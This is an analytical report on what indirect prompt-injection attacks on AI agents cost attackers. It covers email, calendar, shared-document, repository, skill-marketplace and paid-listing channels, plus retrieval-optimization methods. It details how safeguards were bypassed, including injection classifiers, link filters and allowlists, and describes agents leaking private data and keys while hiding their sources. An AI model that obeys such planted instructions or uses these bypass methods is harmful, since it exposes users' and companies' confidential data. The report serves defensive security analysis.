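EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, let an outsider steal company data by sending one email. The victim did not have to open the email or click on anything. Aim Labs, which discovered the flaw, says that the email could come from any address and that, as far as it knows, no setting available to a company's administrators could have prevented the attack.

Copilot answers an employee's question by searching her mailbox, files and Teams chats. The attack began when such a search retrieved the attacker's email. To make this more likely, Aim Labs wrote one long email that covered many topics an employee might ask about. The email told its reader to find the most sensitive information at hand and put it in the web address of an image. When Copilot's answer appeared, the browser tried to load the image, which sent the information to the attacker's server. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and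 Gujral, 2025) reports that the victim would have seen what looked like a broken link or image.

Microsoft had protections against each part of the attack. A classifier screened incoming text for injections, but it let the email through because the email addressed its instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned AI. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers but missed links written in an alternative format. The browser loaded images only from approved addresses, which took Aim Labs the most work to get around. Its first method used SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service, and required the victim to accept an invitation. After more searching, it found a Teams service on the approved list that would fetch any address it received. The email also asked its reader not to refer to it, for "compliance reasons", so Copilot did not list it as a source.

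The attacker could get whatever was in Copilot's context at that moment, including the conversation and any emails or files it had retrieved. That data could be very sensitive, but it was less than the whole mailbox.

In the cost model, EchoLeak had a high fixed cost (F) and almost no cost per target (c). Finding the flaws took skilled people and an unknown amount of time, but attacking each target then took only one email. A fix can suddenly make such an attack useless. Reddy and Gujral report that Aim Labs told Microsoft about the flaws in January 2025 and that Microsoft fixed them on its own servers in May, a month before the public announcement. A criminal who had found the same flaws in January would have had about four months to use them. Microsoft told Aim Labs that no customers were affected.

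A slightly older attack on Copilot took less work than EchoLeak but required the user to click a link. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes this attack, from February 2024, in which an email made Copilot collect data from the inbox and place it in the link as invisible characters. Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024. It still regards a required click as a significant obstacle. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated the severity of a different one-click Copilot flaw 6.5 out of 10 in 2026, citing the user interaction. Microsoft had rated EchoLeak 9.3.

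### Later email attacks

The strongest case from 2026 is ReLeak, a set of three more zero-click flaws in Copilot. Cato AI Labs, the successor to Aim's research team, discovered them. According to TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot*, each attack started with an email containing an instruction, which Copilot read when the user asked for help with the inbox. Copilot refused the instruction when the researchers stated it directly, but followed it when they presented it as a routine business requirement.

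The three attacks differed in how the data got out. The first again used a Microsoft service that had permission to load outside addresses. In the second, Copilot wrote the stolen data into a link inside a document and saved the document to the company's online storage, where a Microsoft program that inspects new files opened the link. The third used Copilot's tool for running code. Microsoft has fixed all three vulnerabilities, and the researchers found no sign that anyone had exploited them. As with EchoLeak, an attacker needed only to send an email, although Microsoft had had a year to improve its defenses.

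Researchers have also used email to attack agents other than Copilot. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, an attack that worked against ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user had connected it to Gmail. An email contained visually hidden instructions for the agent to find sensitive data in the inbox, put it in a web address and visit that address. The researchers who discovered ShadowLeak reported it in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed the problem in early August.

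In 2026, Salt Labs emailed a hidden instruction to Manus, an agent that can run its own code. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* reports that Manus recognized the first attempts as malicious and warned the user. The researchers then disguised the payload with a rare encoding. Manus decoded it, ran it, and warned the user only afterward. The code was harmless, and the vendor has since fixed the flaw. The disguise added to the up-front work, because the researchers had to try several encodings before one worked.

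### Calendar invitations

Sending a calendar invitation requires the target's email address, just as sending an email does, and an agent may be more likely to read the invitation. In *Invitation Is All You Need*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) attacked Google's Gemini assistant on the web, on phones and in Google Assistant. In most of their attacks, they put the malicious instruction in the title of a meeting. When the user asked about upcoming meetings, Gemini read that title along with the others. Often, Gemini carried out the instruction only after the user replied with something like "thanks".

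The delay got around one of Gemini's safeguards. Gemini consists of a central model and several specialized agents, and only the central model can call an agent. The calendar agent therefore could not call the home appliance agent to open a window. But it passed the meeting title to the central model, which followed the instruction in it when the user sent their next message.

Using their own accounts and devices, the researchers got Gemini to open a window, switch on a boiler, delete a meeting and start a Zoom call that streamed the user's video. They also got it to send the titles of six meetings to an outside server. The paper lists 14 attack scenarios, but for disinformation it relies on someone else's earlier demonstration, and it only explains how an attacker could build a worm that spreads through a victim's contacts.

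Nassi and colleagues rated how easy the attacks were on six scales from 0 (hardest) to 3 (easiest):

| Requirement | What the attack took | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | A laptop | 3 |
| Expertise | A computing graduate's skills | 2 |
| Opportunity | Possible at any time | 3 |
| Knowledge | The target's email address | 2 |
| Preparation | Less than a day | 3 |
| User's part | A common request, such as asking about meetings | 2 |

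The average is 2.5, which counts as "very likely" on the paper's scale (2.4 or higher). The rating measures effort, so it can't serve as an attack success rate (q), and the researchers don't report how often the attacks failed. Less than a day of a graduate's time is still the best available estimate of the fixed cost of an invitation attack, although it probably leaves out the time the researchers spent finding wording that worked.

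The victim's settings can block an invitation. Google Calendar lets users add invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after they have responded. Nassi and colleagues think most people keep the default, but they did not measure this. They add that the "known senders" setting may reveal to strangers that they aren't in the user's contacts, which could discourage people from choosing it. An attacker who has exchanged emails with the victim may already count as known.

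The researchers told Google about the techniques in February 2025. Google responded by requiring confirmation for more sensitive actions, handling web addresses more strictly and adding classifiers to detect injections. In its statement, Google called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had sent it videos of them.

### Shared documents

An attacker can reach many people's assistants by sharing a document. GeminiJack was a flaw in Gemini Enterprise, which employees use to search their company's data. In an example from Noma Security, which found the flaw, the attacker shares a Google Doc about budgets that contains hidden instructions, and the employees receive no notification. If any employee later searched for budgets, Gemini would have retrieved the document, according to TechFinitive's *GeminiJack zero-click vulnerability exposes dangerous underbelly of the AI revolution*.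 As with EchoLeak, an image request carried the stolen information out. Noma told Google about the flaw in June 2025, and the two companies had resolved it by November, SC Media reports. Google has not published the details of its fix.

An email to the buyer increases the attacker's exposure (N) only by the number of tasks she gives her own assistant. A document in a company-wide search increases it by the number of tasks from everyone who asks about the document's subject. If 500 employees each search for budgets once a year, a single budget document has an exposure of 500 a year at no extra cost.

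An attacker can place a payload in a single spreadsheet cell, as in one case that Chang and colleagues examined. When the user asked a command-line assistant about a customer named Johann, the payload made the assistant collect information from other customers' rows and print it in a special code. The Mac's terminal program interpreted the code and sent the information out as part of a network request. Because the assistant used no tool to send the information, restricting its tools would not have been enough to prevent the leak.

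### Comparing the three

| | Email | Calendar invitation | Shared document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can send or share it | Anyone with the address | Anyone with the address, unless settings exclude strangers | Anyone with an account, unless the company blocks outside sharing |
| Does it arrive unasked? | Yes, though perhaps in the spam folder | Yes, if the user accepts invitations from everyone | Yes, sometimes without a notification |
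| What the victim may notice | An odd email, if she opens it | An odd title in her calendar | Little, unless she opens the file |
| How long an agent can find it | Until someone deletes it, though newer mail competes with it | Mainly until the meeting date | As long as the attacker shares it |
| Can the attacker change it later? | No | Yes, by updating or canceling the meeting | Yes |

Invitations are the most predictable of the three channels, because people regularly ask an assistant what is on their calendar and the answer covers only a few events. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) notes that the attack by Nassi and colleagues included no reconnaissance of the victim, and that the payload could take effect again whenever the user asked about her calendar, though this was not guaranteed. However, the calendar displays the invitation's title, so the user may notice a strange one.

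Shared documents give the attacker the most control after delivery. The owner of a shared file can test different wording without sending anything new, or remove the payload once it has worked. An attacker can't change or remove an email after sending it, but more agents can read email. In a 2026 survey by the security company Menlo, quoted by TechRadar, 36% of consumers had given agents access to email, compared with 29% for cloud storage and 27% for calendars.

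### What the attacker still pays for

Mail providers judge senders by their past behavior, so a sender's good reputation is worth money. Of the Storm computers that reported on their deliveries, 81% appeared on a blacklist that some mail operators used to reject spam. Most were already on it when they received their orders, and half of those added later were listed within an hour and a half. A bulk attacker therefore needs a steady supply of fresh accounts or computers. A targeted attack largely avoids this cost. Reddy and Gujral assume that an email like EchoLeak's would get past a company's spam filter, because it is a single plain-text message with no malicious attachment.

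The attacker also has to guess what the victim will ask. A document about budgets does nothing if nobody searches for budgets, and the spreadsheet attack worked only when the user asked about one particular customer. Aim Labs considered researching a target's likely questions but expected that to work relatively poorly, so it covered many topics in one email instead. This takes a little extra writing but no research on each victim, and the same text works for all of them. The attacker must still know which assistant the victim uses, since the EchoLeak email would have done nothing to a Gemini user.

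A long time may pass before an agent reads a payload, and the attacker has to keep a server running to collect the data. Spammers face a similar delay. Most people who visited the fake pharmacy did so within a day, but a tenth took between a week and a month. The server costs little, but the longer it runs, the more time investigators have to find it.

The evidence an email leaves is a greater problem for the attacker. The email stays in the victim's mailbox with the sender's address and the route it took, and the victim's company may keep a backup that the victim can't delete. Attackers can hide the theft more easily than the email. In ShadowLeak, the stolen data left from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's browser and the company's monitoring software might have recorded nothing. An investigator who suspected a leak could still have found the email and read the hidden text.

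Sending in bulk raises the risk of discovery, which matters most when a payload took a lot of work to develop. Suppose each email has a one in 1,000 chance of being noticed and reported to the vendor. An attacker who sends 100 emails has about a 10% chance of discovery, but one who sends 1,000 has a 63% chance. Someone who spent months finding a flaw like EchoLeak could lose it to a single report, so they have good reason to target a few valuable victims, even though more emails cost nothing. A payload that the attacker can rewrite in an afternoon is better suited to mass mailing.

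### An outside sender or a hijacked account

All the email attacks above worked from outside the victim's organization. Aim Labs argues that the central failure is letting a stranger's email direct an assistant to private company data. Reddy and Gujral mention reports that Microsoft's fixes for EchoLeak included an option to keep outside messages away from Copilot in certain contexts. A company that uses such an option removes the attacker's cheapest way in, but the assistant may then miss relevant information. The buyer would lose a lot, because all her suppliers' messages come from outside.

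If an assistant ignores or restricts outside mail, the attacker needs an internal account, and none of the research on these attacks estimates what hijacking one costs. Besides having a trusted label, the account's messages probably pass the mail filter, its invitations come from a known sender, and it may already be able to edit shared files. The attacker can also read the account's old mail to learn what colleagues ask about. Even a careful recipient may be fooled. In an example from Chang and colleagues, a request for details of a planned share sale looks normal because it comes from a coworker.

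Suppose an attacker sends a message to 200 employees of one company, and each message could come up in one agent task. If the attacker uses an outside account, suppose agents read the message in 20% of those tasks and follow its hidden instructions in 1% of the tasks where they read it, for an expected 0.4 successes. With a hijacked employee account, suppose the rates are 40% and 5%, for an expected four successes. If each success is worth $50, using the hijacked account adds $180 in expected value, which may not justify the effort of hijacking it. If each success exposes files worth $5,000, it adds $18,000.

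The attacker can't spread the cost of the account over many companies, because only the account's own organization treats it as internal. The account may also make injection unnecessary. An attacker who has taken over the finance director's account can read her mail directly, and needs an injection only for information that her colleagues can see and she can't. A junior employee's account gives the attacker less direct access, so there is more to gain from injecting a colleague's assistant.

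Hijacking a supplier's account is a possible middle option. The buyer's company would still label the supplier's messages as external, but the buyer already corresponds with the supplier, so its invitations may appear in her calendar automatically and her assistant has a reason to read its emails. The attacker could also use the account against the supplier's other customers.

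## What does it cost to reach agents through code repositories, packages and tool listings?

When a programmer at the buyer's company asks a coding agent to fix a bug in an open-source tool that the company uses, the agent takes in text from several places, and strangers can write in most of them. It reads the bug report, which the code-hosting site GitHub calls an *issue*, and the comments below it. It may also read other people's proposed changes to the code, known as *pull requests*, and the README, a project's introductory documentation. It then looks up and installs the outside packages the tool depends on. The agent's context also includes descriptions of its own tools and any skills the programmer has added.

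An agent only reads an issue or a README, so a careful system can label it as untrusted. Once someone installs a package, tool or skill, the agent runs it or takes direction from it. Gaining this greater authority usually takes an attacker more effort. An issue is available to agents as soon as it is posted, but a new package or skill does nothing until someone chooses it. An attacker can instead steal the access needed to update one that people have already chosen.

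| Channel | Who can write there | Cost of entry | Review | Who may read or run one entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue, comment or pull request | Anyone with a GitHub account | Nothing | None before it appears | Agents working on that project |
| Documentation or dependency list | Maintainers, and outsiders whose changes they accept | The work of making an acceptable change | A maintainer | Agents of anyone who uses the project |
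| New package | Anyone with a registry account | Nothing | Mostly automated | Whoever picks it |
| Update to an existing package | Whoever holds its publishing key | For an outsider, stealing the key | Often none | Everyone who installs the update |
| Tool description | The tool's operator | Hosting | The user's decision to connect the tool | Every agent connected to it |
| Skill | On ClawHub in early 2026, anyone with a week-old GitHub account | Nothing | Little at first, automated scans later | Agents of everyone who installs it |
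| Paid-service listing | Anyone who runs a service | Domain and hosting | Weak | Agents that search the catalog |

The entries for packages and documentation are based on how these systems generally work. An attacker can also write a README in their own repository for free, but then has to attract agents to it, as with a new website.

### An issue that anyone can post

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an attack that required only a GitHub account. The victim's agent used GitHub through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools. The victim had one public repository and several private ones. Anyone can open an issue on a public repository, so the attacker posted one there containing a payload.

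The researchers acted as both attacker and user, using a demonstration account whose public repository was a Pacman game. When the user asked Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues, the agent followed the planted instructions. It read the private repositories and put what it found in a pull request on the public one. The leaked information included the names of private projects, the user's salary and a plan to move to South America.

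The attacker did not need a server to collect the data, because the agent published it on GitHub. But the owner could see it there too, along with the issue that caused the leak. The attack also depended on the user's settings. Claude Desktop, the program in the demonstration, asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, although Invariant Labs says that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop checking. Invariant Labs sells tools for detecting such attacks, and it demonstrated this one but did not report a success rate.

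In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, a short commentary on the finding, Willison (2025) called it another case of his "lethal trifecta". A single, genuine GitHub tool supplied all three parts, so the attacker didn't have to tamper with any software. Invariant Labs argue that GitHub therefore can't solve the problem alone, and recommend limiting an agent to one repository per session.

GitHub (2025) later changed its MCP server to block calls that would expose passwords or similar secrets in public repositories, though users can usually override the block. The change makes a successful attack less valuable but does not make it harder to post an issue. It probably would not have stopped the leak in the demonstration, because salaries and travel plans do not look like passwords.

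### An agent that reads every issue

A planted issue normally has no effect until someone asks an agent to read it, but some projects have an agent process each new issue automatically. On December 21, 2025, the developers of Cline, an open-source coding agent, set up Claude to sort incoming issues and gave it access to a command line. In *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account of what followed, Rizwan (2026) calls this arrangement "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

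In *Clinejection*, the security researcher Adnan Khan (adnanthekhan, 2026) explained how an attacker could publish a new release of Cline by opening an issue. An instruction in the issue's title would lead Claude, which sorted the issues, to install a package containing the attacker's code. The sorting job's limited permissions prevented that code from changing Cline's source or publishing anything, but the job shared a store of temporary files with the job that published Cline's nightly test versions. The attacker could replace some of those files, wait for the nightly job to use them, and steal its publishing keys, which also worked for Cline's regular releases.

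Khan tested the first step on a copy of the repository, and Claude ran his code in every attempt, though he doesn't say how many he made. He reported the flaw on January 1, 2026, and got no substantive response until he published it on February 9. Cline then removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its keys, but deleted the wrong key for npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages.

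On February 17, someone used the remaining key to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line program, which installed OpenClaw, a different AI agent, on the user's computer. It was available for about eight hours. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) quotes an estimate of 4,000 downloads. This is plausible, since a report excerpted in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* says the program had around 90,000 downloads a week, or about 4,300 every eight hours. Some downloads probably came from automated systems rather than separate users. Cline says that OpenClaw is not malicious and that nobody stole any user data.

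The attacker may have got the key through prompt injection, but SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that the exact method has not been publicly confirmed. Khan saw signs that someone had tampered with the shared files between January 31 and February 3, and considered the issue-sorting agent the most obvious way in. Either way, the flaw gave anyone with a free account a route to the keys.

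Finding such a route takes skilled work, which is part of the fixed cost (F), but a later attacker may not have to repeat it. Khan notes that other researchers had already published the dangerous configuration and that he had released a tool for tampering with shared build files. An attacker could have combined the two for much less than the cost of inventing them.

### Installed content gets more authority

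The 4,000 downloads show the advantage of taking over an established package. People were already installing Cline, so whoever published the altered version did not have to persuade them to try an unknown program. Someone who publishes a new package can list it in the registry for free but has to find users for it.

When a user connects an agent to an MCP server, the server supplies text describing what each of its tools does. Chu warns that a malicious server can hide instructions in these descriptions and that the agent cannot tell such a server from a legitimate one. The agent reads the descriptions whenever it loads the tools, but the user may never see them. The attacker has to run the server and get people to connect to it, and none of the research here estimates what that costs.

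A skill is a set of instructions that the user installs for the agent. In *Beyond Maliciousness*, Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) describe installation as giving a skill the standing to direct the agent in later sessions. The skill can use the files, passwords and network access that the agent already has, without receiving any new privileges. Unit 42, the security research group at Palo Alto Networks, similarly says that a malicious skill can act through any account the agent is logged in to.

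Pandey and colleagues examined 6,309 skills from two marketplaces in July and August 2026. They found evidence that half could run shell commands, 31% could access the network and 13% could access credentials. They used language models to infer most of this from the files, and they left out the most and least popular skills, so the shares don't describe either marketplace as a whole. Since most of these skills were not malicious, the figures suggest that a malicious skill that asks to run commands would not stand out.

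A skill's author can also list tools that the agent may use without asking. In at least one major agent, this list removes the confirmation prompts for those tools but doesn't restrict the agent to them. The author may therefore be able to turn off some confirmations by adding a line to the file, whereas an attacker who posts an issue depends on the user having turned them off. Only 770 of the 6,061 skills with readable headers declared any tools, and 59% of those understated what they could do.

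### Malicious skills on ClawHub

ClawHub is a marketplace where users of OpenClaw share skills. In early February 2026, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish there (The Hacker News, 2026). Koi (2026), a software security company, checked all 2,857 skills then on the site and found 341 malicious ones. It attributed 335 of these to a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc.

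Once an attacker has written one malicious skill, publishing more takes almost no extra effort. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) cites a count of at least 1,184 malicious skills from twelve accounts, one of which published 677. The attackers also inflated download counts and ratings to place their skills above legitimate ones. *Technical Report* (2026), another study of ClawHub, reports that attackers uploaded many skills at a time and republished the same one under new names or accounts. A week's wait for each account does little to stop an attacker who can prepare several accounts at once.

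The malware may have been the largest expense. Koi said the Mac version was probably Atomic Stealer, which criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. If the attackers paid for one month, the malware cost them about $1.50 to $3 for each of the 335 skills, before labor. The cost per success is unknown because Koi counted skills, not the people who installed them.

Most of the ClawHavoc skills told the user to install a supposed prerequisite, which was actually malware, by downloading a program or pasting in a command, so they were not clear cases of prompt injection. An agent with a command line might carry out such a step itself, but Koi describes people doing it. Three skills outside the campaign relied on ordinary malicious code. Two hid a backdoor in otherwise working code, and the third, disguised as a weather tool, sent the agent's stored credentials to an outside address. *MalSkillBench*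 (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and concluded that most were familiar software attacks adapted to a new format.

Some of the skills did exploit the agent. One made every later session fetch and run code from the attacker, even if the user never used the skill again. Another set of skills included a script that rewrote the agent's standing instructions. In the cost model, installing such a skill once adds every future session to the attacker's exposure (N) at no further cost.

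Later studies found a much smaller share of malicious skills. Koi's first count came to 12% of ClawHub, and its second, in mid-February, came to about 8% of more than 10,700 skills. By June, *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) had confirmed only 48 malicious skills among 30,228, or 0.16%. The studies used different detection methods, so the drop doesn't measure how well the marketplace's defenses worked. ClawHub has since added user reporting and automated scans, which make removal more likely, but *MalSkills* (2026) found 262 previously undisclosed malicious skills in three registries that claim to check for them, including ClawHub.

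### Listings for paid services

Agents can also find services in a catalog and pay for them without a person taking part. In x402, a protocol for such payments, the agent requests something such as a weather forecast from a server, the server replies with a price, and the agent resends the request with a signed payment. A catalog called Bazaar lists over 13,000 of these servers.

In *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol*, Li, Wang and Wang (2026) tested whether false listings could lead agents to an attacker's server. They built a search tool that imitated Bazaar and filled it with entries from a public catalog. The tool compared each request with service names, descriptions and tags, then gave the agent the ten best matches. Three models then chose a service for 15 requests in each of 12 categories.

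| What the attacker added to each category | How often the models chose an attacker's service |
|---|---|
| One listing with text crafted to attract models | 69% to 72%, depending on the model |
| One ordinary-looking fake listing | 27.5% |
| Five ordinary-looking fake listings | 60.2% |

The models chose fakes much less often when there was more competition. With five ordinary fakes, they chose one of them 93% of the time in the document category, but 13% to 20% of the time in the crowded cryptocurrency category.

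Li and colleagues put the protocol cost of these listings at about $0, because adding one requires no payment on the blockchain. This figure excludes hosting and domains, and each of the ordinary fakes had its own domain. At the $20 a year assumed earlier for a domain and hosting, five fakes would cost $100, while the single crafted listing would cost $20 and attract more agents. Improving the wording was therefore a better use of money than adding listings, although the $20 doesn't include the labor of writing the crafted listing. An attacker might also save money by registering many services under one domain. In April 2026, a single domain accounted for 77.5% of the 13,760 entries in the live registry.

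The figure also leaves out what a listing earns. Many x402 services charge a cent or less per request. If an attacker charges one cent, and 70% of the agents that search choose the service and pay once, the attacker needs about 2,900 searches to recover $20. The study does not estimate how many real agents search for a given service. It also measures only which service the agent chooses, so it doesn't show that the agent would pay for a useless answer.

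An attacker may care less about the fee than about getting the agent to read a payload. Once the agent has chosen the service, it reads whatever the server sends back, which could include one. The listing would then be a cheap way to deliver the payload. The listing itself may contain only misleading claims and no instructions, like the flattering product reviews described earlier.

### Why a few readers can be enough

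In the cost model, a high value per success (v) can make up for a very small exposure. An issue on one project may reach only one coding agent, while an email can be sent to 10,000 people, but that agent may be able to run commands, read passwords or access the keys for publishing software.

Suppose an attacker puts $5,000 of skilled work into an issue that one agent will read, with a 10% chance of success. If success yields publishing keys worth $100,000 to the attacker, the expected return is $10,000, twice the cost. Against an office assistant with access to data worth $50, the same attack would have an expected return of $5. When only one agent reads the payload, the attack is profitable if the chance of success times the value of success (q·v) is greater than the cost of the work (F).

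An agent's official permissions can be a poor guide to v. Cline's issue-sorting agent could only read the repository and write to issues, but an attacker could get from it to the publishing keys through shared files. The keys then gave access to thousands of computers in a few hours. An attacker may not keep such access for long, because security companies monitor popular packages. According to a report excerpted in the AI Incident Database, StepSecurity's monitoring system detected the altered version of Cline 14 minutes after its release, although Cline took nearly eight more hours to withdraw it.

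An attacker can post text where privileged agents are likely to read it, though posting can't increase an agent's privilege. The publishers of the ClawHavoc skills seem to have chosen subjects that would reach such agents. Koi counted 111 of the campaign's skills that posed as cryptocurrency tools, whose users were likely to have a wallet worth stealing.

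## How does an attacker get the planted text read?

An attacker who has placed a payload still has to get an agent to read it. The buyer's mailbox may hold 20,000 emails, but her assistant may read only five of them to answer a question. If the attacker's email isn't one of the five, the attack fails, however well written the payload is. The read rate (r) depends mostly on how the agent finds what it reads.

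| Route | What decides whether the agent reads the text | What the attacker pays for, besides placing the text |
|---|---|---|
| Message that the agent processes on arrival | Whether the user has set the agent to handle every new item | Nothing |
| Document that a search picks from a store | How closely the text matches the request, compared with everything else in the store | Guessing the request and wording the text to match it |
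| Page that the agent finds through a search engine | The page's ranking, then the agent's choice of which results to open | Content, links and a domain that the search engine ranks well |

An agent that handles every new item will read close to 100% of the payloads an attacker plants, whatever they are about. Cline's issue-sorting agent worked this way, as does an assistant that summarizes each incoming email. With the other two routes, the payload has to compete with genuine material to be read.

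### How an assistant searches a store of documents

Many assistants search a mailbox or a company's files by meaning, then pass the best matches to the language model. This is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The search relies on an *embedding* of each text, a list of numbers that a separate model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The system computes an embedding for every document in advance. When a request comes in, it computes the request's embedding and finds the documents whose embeddings are closest.

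The usual measure of closeness is *cosine similarity*. For two embeddings u and v, it is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two lists, and the bottom is the product of the two lists' lengths as vectors. The result lies between −1 and 1. In *top-K retrieval*, the system passes on only the K documents with the highest scores.

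Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the buyer asks, "What are our payment terms with this supplier?", and the embedding of her request is (4, 3).

| Text in the store | Embedding | Similarity to her request |
|---|---|---|
| Email about an invoice from the supplier | (12, 5) | 0.97 |
| Supply contract | (3, 4) | 0.96 |
| Canteen menu | (3, −4) | 0.00 |
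| Payload alone | (−5, 12) | 0.25 |
| Payload with added words about payment terms | (1, 1) | 0.99 |

The contract's score is (4 × 3 + 3 × 4) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. If K is 2, the assistant reads the invoice email and the contract but not the payload. With the added words, the payload scores highest, and the assistant reads it instead of the contract. The payload only has to match the request better than the second-best genuine document does.

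### Payloads that no search returned

Many laboratory tests of indirect prompt injection put the payload where the agent is certain to read it. A typical test puts the payload in the latest email and has the user ask about the latest email. That is realistic for an agent that processes mail on arrival, but not for one that searches a data store. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a search would return a payload when users asked ordinary questions.

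The researchers used 11 public document collections from a standard benchmark for search systems, covering subjects such as medicine, finance and fact checking. The collections ranged from tens of thousands of documents to 8.8 million. For each collection, they took 100 questions, added one malicious text per question, and checked whether it appeared in the top five results. A text containing only the payload, an instruction for the model to answer "Yes" to anything, never reached the top five in any collection.

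This result is less surprising than it sounds, because the payload was unrelated to the questions. An attacker would normally surround it with relevant text, as Aim Labs did by hand in the EchoLeak email. But relevant text doesn't always help: the researchers report that an earlier method that put ordinary company descriptions before the payload had a read rate of practically zero in their setting.

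Their own method splits the malicious text into the instruction and a short string of words whose only purpose is to match the expected question. In seven of the 11 collections, a string of 5 to 10 tokens (words or pieces of words) put the text in the top five almost every time. MS MARCO and ArguAna were harder, and the method usually needed around 15 tokens to succeed more than 80% of the time. Copying the question in front of the instruction worked less well, and on ArguAna it succeeded only about 20% of the time.

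The size of the collection made little difference. One with 5.4 million documents was as easy to attack as one with 36,000. Competition from genuine documents mattered more. Chang and Bao's team measured it as the similarity between the question and the fifth-best genuine document. This averaged about 0.64 in a medical collection where the attack never failed. In MS MARCO it averaged 0.75 for the questions where the attack succeeded and 0.82 for those where it failed. An attacker therefore has a better chance with a question that few documents in the collection answer well.

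### Why matching a question costs cents

Finding the matching words cost $0.21 per target question with embedding models from OpenAI or Voyage AI, and at most $0.76 with a more expensive one from Alibaba. The attacker has to find a string that scores well without seeing inside the embedding model. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10^47 possible ten-token strings, too many to try. The researchers' method learns from the scores of earlier attempts, so it needed at most 150,000 calls to the embedding model per question.

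At $0.21 for 150,000 calls, a million embedding calls cost $1.40. Embedding is cheap because the model only turns a short text into numbers and doesn't generate any text. Attackers can also run an open model themselves. The search took 1.6 to 7.6 minutes on one H100, a data-center chip, depending on the model. If renting the chip costs $3 an hour, the search costs 8 to 38 cents.

The attacker can do all this without touching the victim's system, so failed attempts can't alert anyone, whereas testing a payload against a live product might. The attacker can also reuse the matching words with a new payload. In one test on other texts, words that the researchers had optimized for a different payload raised the similarity from around −0.1 to as much as 0.76.

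However, the $0.21 buys a match with only one question, which someone still has to ask. Suppose an attacker pays $0.21 for the matching words and emails the text to 1,000 employees at one cent each. If 5% of them ask the expected question once, and the search returns the email in 90% of those cases, agents read it 45 times for $10.21, or about 23 cents per reading. If only one employee in 1,000 asks the question, the expected number of readings falls to 0.9, at about $11 each. The cost per reading therefore depends far more on guessing a question that many employees will ask than on the price of the matching words.

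### One email in the Enron mailbox

Chang and Bao's team then tested complete attacks on agents, using a real mailbox from the Enron collection. They had a language model use the mailbox's history to write ten questions the owner might often ask, and added one malicious email for each. In the most serious attack, the email was meant to make the agent run code that would send out the user's SSH keys, which are files that give access to other computers.

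According to the paper's abstract, a single email led GPT-4o to leak the keys in over 80% of trials. The results table gives an average of 80% for the best version of the attack, with a standard deviation of 7 percentage points. These trials used a system of several cooperating agents, whereas a single agent running on GPT-4o almost never leaked the keys.

| How the email was worded | Leaks by a single GPT-4o agent | Leaks by several GPT-4o agents |
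|---|---|---|
| Payload alone, placed directly in the agent's context | 2% | 58% |
| Question copied in front of the payload | 2% | 56% |
| Optimized words in front of the payload | 4% | 72% |
| Optimized words and the question | 2% | 80% |

The researchers suggest that the agent that ran the code never saw the email and trusted the code because it came from another agent. The version of the attack that worked best against several GPT-4o agents led to leaks in only 36% of trials with the smaller GPT-4o mini.

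In this test, a copy of the question was enough to get the email read. It put the email in the top five every time, at no cost, so the optimized words didn't improve the read rate. They did help in another test, where the email tried to make the agent spread a phishing message. The agents often rewrote the user's question before searching, and a copy of the original question reached the top five only 56% of the time with GPT-4o. The optimized words still succeeded every time. In a separate test on the public collections, rephrasing the questions reduced the read rate by less than 10% in most cases, and the researchers recovered the loss by preparing for several phrasings at once.

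The 80% figure also depends on several assumptions that favor the attacker:

- **The attacker knows the question.** The questions came from the mailbox's own history, which an outsider can't read. The most successful version even included the exact question.
- **The attacker knows the embedding model.** Text that the researchers had optimized for other embedding models reached the top five on OpenAI's model in at most 30% of cases. Text optimized for OpenAI's model carried over better, with an average of 74% across the eight models in the test.
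- **The agents run on an older language model.** OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024, and newer models may be less willing to follow the payload once they have read it.
- **The agents can run code and reach the keys.** An assistant without those privileges could not have leaked them.

Not knowing the embedding model may be a small obstacle. An attacker could prepare one email for each of four likely models, which would cost about $3 in total even at the highest price in the study, though sending more emails would make the attack easier to notice. With OpenAI's model, the read rate fell from 80% to almost zero when the researchers moved the matching words 20 tokens further into the text. A mail system that adds the sender's name and the date before computing the embedding could therefore disrupt the match by accident.

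### Attacks that do not know the question

An attacker who targets a known question can guess common ones in advance. *Sweeping Promptable Spoofs under the DirtyRAG* argues that such attacks are unrealistic because the attacker might have to watch a conversation as it happens, which overstates the difficulty. But guessing is still the weakest part of the retrieval-barrier attack, and other researchers have tried to do without it.

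*MIRAGE* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed results. Its attacker cannot see the users' questions or the embedding model, and can add only one document to the store. The attack starts with a genuine document and uses a language model to generate questions that different kinds of readers might ask about it. The attack then produces a false document that answers those questions in ordinary prose.

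The researchers ran 1,000 trials on each of three collections. They also tested a simpler attack, in which the added document contains an injected instruction. The table shows how often each document reached the top five.

| | Biomedical papers | Financial reports | Recent events |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRAGE, questions about one fact | 75.7% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Simple injection, questions about one fact | 59.6% | 99.8% | 98.6% |
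| MIRAGE, questions about a whole document | 40.2% | 40.5% | 89.7% |
| Simple injection, questions about a whole document | 33.8% | 43.7% | 92.4% |

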